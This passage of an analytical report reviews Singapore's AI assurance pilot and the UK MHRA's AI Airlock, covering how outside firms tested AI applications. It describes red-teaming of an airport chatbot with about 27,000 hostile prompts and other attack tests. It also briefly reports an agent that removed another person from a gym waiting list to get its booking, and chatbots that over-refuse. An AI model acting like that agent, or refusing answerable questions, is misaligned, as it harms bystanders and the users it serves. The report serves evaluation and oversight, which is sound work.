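The foundation is named after a toolkit that IMDA released in a trial version in May 2022 for companies to use on their own systems. PwC's *Building trust in AI* describes it as a way to assess systems against stated principles and claims. The 11 principles included transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and human oversight. For each one, the company went through a list of process checks covering how it had built and managed the system and what documents it had as evidence.

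Only fairness, explainability and robustness also had technical tests, which ran on the model itself. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, the fairness test could compare error rates for men and women. The explainability test would show which inputs, such as income, affected the predictions most. The robustness test would alter the inputs slightly and measure how far accuracy fell. The toolkit reported the results without setting a pass mark.

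These tests suited models that learn from labelled examples to predict a category or a number. With a loan model, for example, a borrower either repaid or didn't, so software can count the model's mistakes. Generative AI produces free text, and a summary can be accurate, incomplete and badly worded at once. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives this as one reason deployers found it hard to define a good result. The process checks carried over to generative AI more easily, since a company can document who is responsible for a chatbot much as it would for a loan model.

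### How the pilot worked

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the pilot at an AI summit in Paris. Her ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), lists its aims: to shape future standards and testing services, help a market for outside testing to grow, and give practical input to AI governance frameworks. The organisers set five conditions:

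- The application had to use at least one large language model or a similar model that also handles images, audio or video.
- It had to be in use or about to go into use, which ruled out proofs of concept.
- The work had to be technical testing. Checking whether a company followed its procedures did not count.
- The tester had to examine the whole application as well as the model inside it.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application.

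The fourth condition matters because an application includes a model along with instructions for it, documents for it to consult, and filters on what users can ask. Resaro, one of the testing firms, reports in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass or fail tests for made-up facts depending on the instructions and the subject. A deployer would therefore have learned little about its own product from a good score for the model alone.

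The foundation matched some deployers with testers, and others joined with a partner. Each pair then chose the risks to test, a metric for each risk, the test data, and a way to grade the outputs. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the UK, the US and Taiwan.

The 17 applications came from ten industries. Nine were in full use, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served people inside an organisation, and twelve had a person in the loop. The pilot therefore offers more evidence about tools that help employees than about software that acts alone. Only three applications used a language model to coordinate an agent, a system that carries out several steps by itself.

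Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete output, a priority for 15 of the 17. Nine were concerned about breaking rules specific to their field, nine about harmful content and five about unfair bias. They did not have time to test every risk on their lists.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital has an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts the main facts and uses US guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital wanted to use it at scale without a person checking every summary. It already had an automated quality score from an open-source tool, but it wasn't sure that the score matched a doctor's judgment. A general score may give every statement in a summary equal weight, so a wrong number of polyps could lower the score no more than a trivial omission.

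The consulting firm SoftServe replaced the single score with separate checks, which AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes:

1. The hospital changed its prompt so that the application listed eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, in a fixed format that software could read.
2. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past cases.
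3. Scripts compared the application's facts with the experts' facts, and its recommendation with theirs.
4. Another script applied the guidelines to the facts the application had extracted, to check whether its recommendation followed from them.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential, but they disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several findings each lead to the same advice. For example, a guideline might call for an early return visit if a patient has either one large polyp or many small ones. For a patient with both, the application could miscount the small polyps and still recommend the right date. A test of the final output would count this as a success, even though the same miscount could lead to the wrong date for a patient with only small polyps.

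The checks themselves had faults. The script for the guidelines did not cover some unusual cases, and SoftServe did not get round to checking whether the experts' answers were consistent. The case study reports that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than asking for all eight at once. But SoftServe extracted facts one at a time from the experts' reference answers, while the hospital asked for all eight at once from the original reports, so the difference may come partly from the texts.

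A hundred cases is also a small sample for this purpose. Even if the application had made no mistakes, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 cases, the number the case study mentions for validating accuracy in real use, a perfect result would lower that limit to 0.3%.

The only change the case study records is the new output format. It suggests others, such as showing the passage each fact came from and sending low-confidence cases to a person, but does not report whether the hospital adopted them. It also concludes that an expert has to stay involved, so the hospital still seems far from its original aim of doing without manual checks.

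### An airport chatbot under attack

AskMax answers travellers' questions on Changi Airport's website and app. It was one of the few applications in the pilot open to the public, and two firms tested it for different faults (AI Verify Foundation, *AskMax*, 2025).

The French firm PRISM Eval tried to make the chatbot give undesirable answers. Its software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts across six areas, including hate, illegal activities and misinformation, and refined them in response to the chatbot's answers. A language model then graded each answer from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it took to get an undesirable answer, so a higher number means a more robust chatbot.

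The airport then had to decide what result was good enough, and there was no accepted threshold for public chatbots. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with language models from its leaderboard, but the comparison was rough because those models lack the airport's filters and documents. In the end, the airport judged the results by its own expectations of quality.

Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated ordinary customers. It generated about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base and looked for made-up facts, toxic language and over-refusal, which means declining to answer questions the chatbot has the information to answer. Without a test for over-refusal, a chatbot could pass safety tests by refusing every question.

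Three automated graders assessed the conversations. One split each answer into claims and checked them against the knowledge base, another checked for toxic language, and the third for needless refusals. Guardrails AI adjusted the graders over three or four rounds until their results matched the criteria it had agreed on with the airport, then had its staff review a sample by hand.

The case study calls 100 conversations per topic statistically robust. That is true for common faults, but a fault that appears in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the 100. Rare faults need far larger tests. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, puts the number at about 10,000 prompts per risk category to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. The arithmetic is wrong. If a fault occurs with probability *p*, the chance of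 seeing it at least once in *n* random prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000, this comes to 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The corrected figure strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that generating prompts blindly is impractical and that testers should look for likely weak points.

PRISM Eval planned its work in three phases: a first measurement, improvements to the chatbot, and a second measurement to see whether the improvements had worked. The case study gives no scores for either measurement and does not describe the improvements. It reports that early results from the simulated conversations led the testers to change their priorities halfway through.

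### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

Tookitaki sells software that alerts banks to possible money laundering. Its FinMate assistant writes a narrative of each alert for the investigator and answers questions about the case. A wrong name or amount could lead an investigator to close a genuine case, so Tookitaki and Resaro treated inaccuracy as the main risk.

AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) names two main metrics. **Precision** is the share of facts in the narrative that are correct. **Recall** is the share of facts in the alert that the narrative reports correctly. If an alert contains ten facts and the narrative states eight, six of them correctly, precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, and recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The test needs both metrics because a narrative that stated only one fact, and stated it correctly, would have perfect precision but be nearly useless.

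Resaro had no real client data, so it used 400 made-up samples: 200 in English, with alerts of different sizes, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 deliberately corrupted with missing values, typing errors or impossible entries such as negative ages. The corrupted samples are harder to score because a narrative that repeats a negative age is faithful to the record but wrong about the customer. Someone has to decide beforehand what the assistant should do, and the case study recommends giving it explicit instructions for such cases.

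The firm also sent the chatbot 300 questions, some of which broke the rules by asking for other customers' personal data or for ways to get alerts closed automatically. It then checked whether the chatbot refused.

Neither company published the scores. Resaro writes on its website that its testing confirmed the controls were "airtight", a claim that a few hundred questions could not establish. Abhishek Chatterjee, Tookitaki's chief executive, says the work improved the company's testing and made the product more resilient, but he names no specific change.

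Unique, which supplied a research assistant for investment advisers at banks, gave a clearer account of what it changed. The assistant searches a bank's documents and writes an answer from what it finds. In about 200 tests, the testing firm QuantPi measured the two steps separately and showed where poor search results were leading to poor answers. Unique then adjusted the search and the prompts, according to its *AI Verify Foundation*. The company did not publish before-and-after scores, and it acknowledges that the samples were small and the scores hard to interpret without a baseline.

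### Where the effort went

The pilot's main report recommends choosing risks to suit the context, expecting to have to create test data, looking inside the application, and using automated graders cautiously. The case studies provide evidence for each recommendation, and some record how long the work took.

| Application | Test material | Deployer's time | Tester's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy summaries | About 100 past cases | About 30 hours for both together | Included in the 30 hours |
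| Airport chatbot (PRISM Eval's tests) | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours, plus a week's work by the chatbot's developer | About 50 hours |
| Money-laundering assistant | 400 narratives and 300 questions | About 30 hours | About 120 hours |
| Investment research assistant | About 200 samples | About 16 hours | About 60 hours |
| Client email drafts | 20 customer profiles at first, with more added later | About 100 hours | About 520 hours |

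The hours spent on testing depended little on the number of tests. PRISM Eval's software wrote and graded its 27,000 prompts. Testing the email tool, which drafts messages to wealthy clients of Standard Chartered Bank, took more than four times as long. PwC, which tested it, had to turn the bank's rules on style, content and compliance into questions that an automated grader could answer, and then have experts check a sample of the grades. PwC and the bank also spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews before they could start, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025).

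Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried that a model trained abroad would not know what causes racial or religious offence there, or what local law forbids. AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) describes how Fourtitude wrote 68 prompts on 34 sensitive topics. The testing firm AIDX then applied ten attack methods to each prompt, for a total of 680 hostile tests. A standard set of safety questions would have missed most of these topics. Even with prompts written for Malaysia, the two firms found that the software could not determine whether some answers were acceptable.

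Thirteen of the 17 deployers had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. Banks and hospitals have plenty of records, but privacy rules limit who can see them, and experts usually have to label them before software can use them. Although the pilot admitted only real applications, no pair used live data from the application's users, and the tests often used invented customers and questions.

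Testers also had limited access to the inner workings of applications. Four pairs lacked detailed records of what happened between input and output, and Unique withheld some components from its tester to protect its intellectual property. By contrast, Advai, which tested a fact-checking service, could see how the service's agent passed work from one step to the next and used this to refine its attacks.

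Nearly every tester used a language model as a grader, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. (In the main report's text, 14 applications were graded by a language model and 13 by people, but its table reverses these numbers.) Leigh Bates of PwC warns in the report that a grader's reasoning is hard to audit, and that a grader may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application, though PwC had not seen this happen. Most testers compared some of the grades with human judgments. The case studies on the airport and Standard Chartered do not give the rate of agreement, so readers can't judge how far to trust the grades.

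In the Malaysian test, experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low safety scores. They could catch cases where the software was too strict, but they would have missed any offensive answer it had wrongly passed. Reviewing a random sample of the passed answers would have helped them find such errors with little extra work.

One test used New York's method. Fairly AI tested a tool from MIND Interview, a Taiwanese company, that scores candidates' answers to interview questions, and calculated impact ratios by sex, race and both combined. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) reports that Fairly AI gave invented candidates from different groups identical answers and set a minimum ratio of 0.8, although New York's law sets no minimum. Invented candidates can isolate the effect of sex or race, but the case study lists the answers as the tool's only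 input. If the tool never sees a candidate's sex or race, identical answers should get nearly identical scores, and the test would not reveal whether the tool marks down ways of speaking that are more common in one group.

### What the organisers did not collect

IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results of the technical tests". Companies might not have joined otherwise, and the organisers wanted to learn about methods. Because they didn't seek the results, the public can't find out how many of the 17 applications did well, and IMDA probably can't either. Fourtitude's case study contains a chart of results, but only in what it calls disguised form.

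Scores would have been hard to compare anyway, because each pair chose its own risks and metrics. Even metrics with the same name can measure different things. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source supports everything in an answer, or only that nothing in the answer contradicts the source. A chatbot that adds a fact the source doesn't mention would fail under the first definition but pass under the second.

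The published material also doesn't follow the applications after the pilot, so it doesn't show whether any later failed in use or whether the tests had found the cause. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outside testing is feasible, often with 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, but weak evidence that it prevents harm.

All the deployers volunteered. A company that expects bad results, or won't give outsiders access to its systems, has little reason to join, so the average company would probably be harder to test. The testers had an interest in showing that their services work, and their clients had an interest in looking responsible. The pilot's rules required only that the tester be a separate organisation. New York's law sets rules on auditors' independence, and disputes about it have still arisen there.

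### From the pilot to a sandbox and a starter kit

AI Verify Foundation continued the pairings in what it now calls the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 30 case studies, the original 17 and 13 from 2026. The new ones include a chatbot for children, a legal search tool and an agent that helps with hiring. The sandbox may also have tested applications that are not in the compendium.

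Three of the original deployers, Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS, appear again in the 2026 case studies. Fourtitude's new project, a set of filters that adapt to each country's rules, follows directly from its difficulty in Malaysia. Another 2026 case study, AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*, covers a tool for detecting misinformation and advises testing filters within the whole application, because a filter that blocks harmful content can also make the tool return nothing.

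IMDA consulted on a starter kit for testing applications built on language models when the pilot's report appeared, and released the kit in January 2026. The consultation version covered four risks: made-up facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy*, from Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, describes the kit as voluntary guidelines that draw on insights from the pilot. The kit is the clearest use of the pilot's findings in official guidance. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, has since published an adapted version of the kit's procedure in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*. The adapted procedure begins by identifying the relevant risks and deciding how much testing they justify.

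### A proposed standard and accredited testers

Participants in the pilot had asked for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Benchmarking means giving a system a fixed set of tasks and scoring the answers, and red teaming means attacking it to find weaknesses. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal is based on the AI Verify toolkit, the starter kit and the sandbox that succeeded the pilot. If adopted, the standard would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

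The pilot's testers used the proposal's two methods, benchmarking and red teaming, least often. They benchmarked five applications and red-teamed seven, while they tested nine on data made for the application and ten in simulations of unusual situations. A benchmarking standard could still help with custom data by setting out how to build and document a test set, but testers would also need an expert who knows, for example, which mistakes matter in a colonoscopy report.

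Participants had also wanted a way to identify competent testers. The AI Tester Accreditation Programme, announced in May 2026, assesses a firm's technical skills, track record, finances and capacity. Assessors judge the technical skills by comparing the firm's services with guidelines such as the starter kit. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation covers the tester's competence and does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. Accreditation also does not cover changes made to the system after the test.

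IMDA named the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). All five had been testers in the pilot, where they practised the kind of work that the programme assesses, so newcomers may find it harder to qualify. Resaro is also one of the foundation's nine premier members, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, so the foundation has accredited one of its own leading members. Publishing the assessments would help to answer doubts about that accreditation. The scheme still gives companies in Singapore a public list of vetted testers, which employers in New York lack.

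### Testing agents

IMDA released a second starter kit on the same day, for agents. A tester can learn a good deal about a chatbot from its answers alone, but an agent can reach the right result in a way nobody authorised. The kit therefore covers the tools an agent uses, the information it opens, the decisions it makes on the way and whether it stays within its permissions. When Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, announced the kit, he gave the example of an agent in Australia that had to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list, which a tester who checked only whether it got the booking would have missed.

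AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) connects the October measures to the risks of more autonomous systems, such as unauthorised access to sensitive information. The pilot's main report had already argued that testers of agents must look inside the application, but its worked example came from outside the pilot. The new kit therefore relies on wider experience. IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as government agencies and the AI Safety Institute. Like the first kit, the new one is voluntary.

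### The financial regulator's guidelines

Banks and insurers face firmer requirements. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. These supervisory expectations are not law, but the authority uses them when it judges the firms it supervises. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that each firm should decide how to meet them based on the nature and scale of its AI use.

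From 7 October 2027, firms should meet the guidelines' sections on oversight by boards and senior managers and on systems for managing risk. The sections on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on staff capability follow by 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Firms also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). That could increase demand for outside testing, since a bank that buys an AI product will want evidence that it works. The authority plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

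The guidelines make no traceable use of the pilot's findings, although they came out in the same month as IMDA's agent kit and several banks had taken part in the pilot. The documented links are to the authority's own earlier work. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and it meant its November 2025 draft of the guidelines to complement them, according to *Singapore*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A consortium called MindForge then wrote a handbook to help firms apply the guidelines, as Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* explains. Banks such as Standard Chartered and UOB may have drawn on the pilot when they discussed the draft with the authority, but that is a guess.

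### Stronger safeguards under study

Singapore may yet go beyond voluntary testing in other fields. On 6 October 2026, the day before the financial guidelines came out, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI as systems become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). She did not commit the government to a law. The government was studying these safeguards even though no cyber attack by an unsupervised AI agent on its agencies had been reported by then.

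Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said a day later that the government was strengthening its frameworks to account for agents. It is also running its own trials of how to use them responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, also a senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners, as reported in AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). If the government makes testing compulsory for high-risk uses, it will have to decide what score is good enough and who gets to see it, which the pilot left to each pair of companies.

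## The UK's sandbox for AI medical devices

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. The MHRA works with selected developers on real products to see how existing rules apply. It helps design the tests and publishes many of the results, whereas in Singapore's pilot the companies chose the tests and kept the scores to themselves. The Airlock's pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and a second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care is now funding a third phase for three years.

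Software is a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Before a riskier device goes on sale, an organisation authorised to assess devices, called an Approved Body, checks it against the rules. Devices in the lowest-risk class, Class I, generally don't need that check. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains that the rules largely assume a device that stays the same and behaves predictably. But an AI product can change when its maker retrains it or rewords its instructions, or when another company updates the language model it is built on.

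### How the Airlock works

The MHRA invites applications and picks products that raise a question the current rules don't answer. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), two staff members reviewed each application to the pilot. They looked for innovative products that could benefit patients and were ready to test. Developers who wanted to test outside a workshop had to bring their own data and test environment.

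Each chosen developer gets a case manager, and together they write a test plan with hypotheses and methods. The tests take place in up to three settings:

- In a **simulation**, regulators, clinicians and technical experts work through a problem in a workshop.
- In a **virtual** test, the developer runs the product on real or synthetic data.
- In a **real-world** test, the product runs in a hospital or on data from one, but nobody uses its output to treat patients.

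The MHRA looks for gaps in the rules. For each pilot project, its team listed 30 to 40 laws, standards and guidance documents and read 5 to 10 of them closely. It then published the findings with recommendations.

Taking part in the pilot does not give a device approval, and the developer still has to go through the normal process before selling it. The MHRA did not review the technical files that makers compile to show that a device meets the rules, and it did not see the test data. It considered this appropriate because the pilot aimed to find problems in the rules, not to assess the products.

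### The four pilot cases

The MHRA received about 40 applications in two weeks in autumn 2024, roughly three-quarters of them from companies with 50 or fewer employees. It interviewed nine applicants and chose five. One became insolvent, and the other four completed the pilot.

**Philips** was developing AutoImpression, which writes the short conclusion of a radiology report. Testing it requires many varied reports, and the company wanted to know whether a language model could write realistic ones and whether another could grade the results. Philips generated 4,000 synthetic reports based on a public set of American hospital records. Two radiologists compared 20 of them with the originals and reviewed the grading model's scores for 70 conclusions.

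The radiologists agreed with the grader in 84% of their judgments on clarity, 78% on whether the report supported the conclusion, 75% on accuracy and 65% on completeness. The grader tended to give high scores, and it favoured conclusions that recommended further action, even inappropriate action such as surgery that a radiologist wouldn't normally suggest.

The radiologists' scores for the 20 pairs showed no significant positive correlation with each other, so they were a poor standard for checking the automated measures. Philips also planted errors in reports to test whether the grader would detect them, but the MHRA doesn't give a detection rate. The MHRA does report that the language model's training data included the hospital records used in the test, and that nobody assessed the clinical accuracy of AutoImpression itself.

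**AutoMedica** tested SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions using national treatment guidelines and drug information. The aim was to find out whether retrieving passages from trusted sources before answering would prevent hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements by language models. Doctors asked SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o clinical questions without knowing which they were using, and people checked the answers.

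| Version and system | Answers checked | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| First version: ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version: SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version: ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The first version avoided hallucinations partly by refusing to answer too often, and the later version largely fixed this. There were no hallucinations in 436 answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.7% at the 95% confidence level. Twelve of ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations were correct statements that the source didn't support, so the gap in factual errors was smaller than the gap in the table.

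AutoMedica scored a failure to answer as the lowest severity, because a missing answer gives a clinician no wrong information to act on. That rating seems too low if a busy clinician takes a missing answer to mean that no guidance exists. A separate session involved only 19 trainee GPs, and the team did not compare the tool with how doctors currently look up guidelines.

**OncoFlow** prepares breast cancer cases for meetings where specialists decide on treatment. The developer expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain and language models to perform better, and it wanted to measure the trade-off. It used 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from a London hospital trust.

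The rule-based software couldn't handle the varied reports. The best language model extracted the relevant information with about 90% accuracy. The best system for matching patients to treatment guidelines retrieved the right guidance 92% of the time but still hallucinated in 3.4% of cases. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability remained largely unmeasured, because the rule-based software performed too poorly to be a real alternative and the MHRA published no explainability scores comparing the two approaches. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 75% said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important. This shows a demand for explanations, but not whether they lead to better decisions.

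**Newton's Tree** makes FAMOS, a dashboard for monitoring other companies' AI in hospitals. It tracks the quality of incoming data, changes in the AI's outputs and how often staff agree with the AI. The company used chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow to test whether trends in these measures could reveal a risk before it harmed a patient.

An early analysis found that readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. Glasgow used four trainees, who sometimes worked at night. Leeds used three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, all in normal working hours. The MHRA's summary describes the Glasgow result as over-reliance on the AI, but the detailed case study says only that it may suggest over-reliance and that one reader could have caused the trend. The case study's reading is much safer, because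 the analysis covered only 180 reports and the sites differed in both experience and working hours. The case also did not settle how large a change should trigger action, or who should take it.

### When a product goes beyond its purpose

In the pilot, applicants most often asked whether their products counted as medical devices. The MHRA set the question aside for lack of time and returned to it in phase 2. It chose seven of the 51 applications to that phase. Three products went through workshops and both virtual and real-world tests, and the other four went through workshops only.

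A product's intended purpose, as its maker states it, determines whether it is a medical device, which class it belongs to and what evidence it needs. Tortus AI makes TORTUS, which turns conversations between clinicians and patients into notes. The company tested one safeguard that removes invented content and another that blocks attempts to manipulate the model into other tasks.

Without the safeguards, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside the intended purpose, compared with 20% with them. The MHRA does not report how much each of the two safeguards contributed. The filter for invented content probably produced most of the improvement, because the other safeguard worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, where clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the software. A test full of hostile prompts would therefore have overstated that other safeguard's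 value in practice.

Even the lower figure is a problem for the rules. A note-taking tool that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned may be functioning as a higher-risk device, even if its maker never changed the stated purpose and the manual includes a disclaimer.

The same issue came up in a workshop that discussed Numan's weight-loss assistant. Participants treated general advice on diet as wellness support, but they became less sure when the assistant remembered a person's symptoms and explained their blood results, even though each feature seemed low-risk on its own. They also relied on disclaimers when discussing products in the abstract, but judged concrete examples by what the product did. The MHRA concluded that makers should regularly review how features work together and show assessors sample outputs, because assessors can learn too little from the wording of a claim.

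### Measuring performance against an imperfect standard

Two phase 2 products read images of tissue to help diagnose cancer. Developers of such tools usually compare them with an existing test or a pathologist's opinion, which may itself be wrong.

Octopath's developers reported that their tool found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. The number of dividing cells is a sign of how fast a tumour is growing. Chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells were dividing. Suppose a pathologist marks 100 dividing cells and the tool marks those and 32 others. If the pathologist's count is the standard, only 76% of the tool's detections are scored as correct, even if all 32 extra cells are dividing. Octopath's figures are a good reason to question that standard, but they do not prove that the tool is better than a pathologist, because Octopath took part only in a workshop and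 the MHRA presents the figures as illustrations.

Panakeia, which makes PANProfiler Colorectal, suggested reporting, alongside the traditional measures, how often its tool gives a definite answer and could replace a laboratory test. A tool that answers only the easy half of its cases can be very accurate on them, but the laboratory still has to test the rest. The MHRA accepted that such figures can be useful, but kept the traditional measures and recommended that developers justify any departure from them.

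### How an approved device can change

Current rules require a maker to go back to its Approved Body if it makes a significant change to a device. This principle is old, but makers and Approved Bodies apply it inconsistently to AI. Panakeia compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of PANProfiler. The update used better-checked data and improved performance without changing the tool's purpose or risk class. Panakeia judged that the rules could accommodate the update, but it found no clear guidance on when an improvement counts as significant. Companies might therefore delay useful fixes by submitting everything again, or release risky changes unchecked.

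A predetermined change control plan is meant to deal with this. The maker writes the plan before the device's first assessment and sets out:

1. which changes it expects to make, and which are outside the plan;
2. what would trigger each change;
3. what tests the new version must pass, and with what results;
4. who signs off the change, and how the maker will record it;
5. how the maker will monitor the new version and restore the old one if necessary.

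The Approved Body assesses the plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without a full new assessment, but must go back to the Approved Body for any other change.

NHS England wrote such a plan for Safe Summarisation, which drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. It covers changes to the tool's instructions, reference data, underlying language model and monitoring. The hospital system continuously measures how often the tool invents or omits information, and a new version must meet thresholds on the same measures before release. The developers found that an automated grader couldn't be the only check, which fits what Philips found in the pilot.

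The cases showed that these plans are difficult to write. A list of technical changes isn't enough, because the same kind of change can be minor or major. For Safe Summarisation, switching to a new model from the same family might be minor, but switching to one that reasons differently might not be. DeepX Health, which makes a tool for sorting skin lesions by cancer risk, discussed gradually reducing the number of results that a clinician has to confirm. The AI would stay the same, but its mistakes would be more likely to reach patients.

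Setting thresholds is also difficult. Suppose a tool invents something in 1% of its summaries and a new version does so in 2%. Staff would need to check about 2,300 summaries from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 640,000 from each, they could detect a rise from 1% to 1.05%, which might make little difference to patients. The MHRA therefore wants clinical reasons for thresholds as well as statistical ones. By contrast, Eye2Gene, which helps to identify rare inherited eye diseases, has few patients, and genetic tests often can't confirm whether it was right.

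Overall thresholds can also work against small groups of patients. A skin cancer tool might detect 92% of cancers in patients with lighter skin, who make up 95% of patients, and 70% in those with darker skin, for an overall rate of 90.9%. An update that raises detection to 85% for patients with darker skin but lowers it to 91% for those with lighter skin would bring the overall rate down to 90.7%. A plan that forbids any overall fall would block this update, even though it cuts the gap between the groups from 22 percentage points to 6. Participants in DeepX's workshop discussed this conflict but did not settle how much loss for one group is acceptable to help another.

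Small changes can also add up. If the plan allows each update to lower a tool's detection rate by one percentage point from the previous version, five updates can take the rate from 92% to 87% without breaking the plan. Comparing every update with the version the Approved Body assessed would prevent this. The MHRA lists cumulative change among the topics future guidance should cover.

Enforcing a plan is even harder when the device maker doesn't initiate the change. A supplier can alter the underlying model, and clinicians may check outputs less carefully as they come to trust a tool. TORTUS had a precision score of 0.989 in real use, or about one error in every hundred items, and workshop participants worried that users would stop looking for such rare errors. They suggested tracking how long users spend reviewing outputs and how much they edit them. Both are indirect measures, since a quick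 review of a good summary may be adequate.

British law did not formally provide for these plans during the tests. The cases are therefore useful evidence about how to write a plan, but not about how well an Approved Body would supervise one over years of updates.

### What the evaluators found

The MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each phase. For the pilot, a team led by Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham observed meetings, analysed documents and surveys, and interviewed 25 people in 29 sessions. For phase 2, the research agency Woodnewton used interviews, observation and questionnaires.

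Participants in both phases were largely positive. Pilot developers said they understood the rules better, had improved their safety testing and had gained public profile and legitimacy. The MHRA's staff discussed unclear rules with the people who had to apply them, and Woodnewton found clear evidence that the agency had learned from this.

Time was the main complaint. Pilot developers met the MHRA at least weekly, and some found that writing a test plan took longer than expected. Most thought the work was worthwhile because they would have had to do much of it eventually. The three phase 2 developers who ran full tests had about five months for testing and one for analysis, but the Airlock's technical experts thought testing alone needed 6 to 12 months. Neither published summary gives the financial cost to the developers or the MHRA, so readers can't judge whether the same staff would have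 achieved more by writing guidance directly.

Some workshops were too theoretical, and people who knew the regulations well could dominate the discussion. One stakeholder in the pilot complained that many people attended without contributing. The short timetable also left work unfinished. Newton's Tree was still completing its analysis when the MHRA published the pilot's results, seven months after testing ended.

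Participants' most consistent criticism of phase 2 was that it had done too little to clarify guidance and change policy. This matters more than the high satisfaction scores because the Airlock's purpose is to improve the rules. The evaluations asked people about their experience but did not compare participants with similar companies outside the Airlock or measure whether safe products reached patients sooner.

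### A small group of well-prepared firms

One good example can show that a rule is unclear, but eleven completed cases can't show how common the problem is. The MHRA also selected participants for readiness, and the Nottingham team found that the pilot's developers had already thought carefully about their regulatory questions. As in Singapore's pilot, less careful companies are probably missing from the sample.

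Working closely with these firms has risks for the regulator. The MHRA and OncoFlow jointly wrote a statement explaining the product, and firms gain legitimacy from taking part. Staff who have spent months helping a company may come to see the rules from its point of view, or find it harder to criticise the product later. The Nottingham team identified a tension between staying independent and giving constructive guidance. Approved Bodies also advise the programme, so organisations that may later assess these products hear about them early, from their developers.

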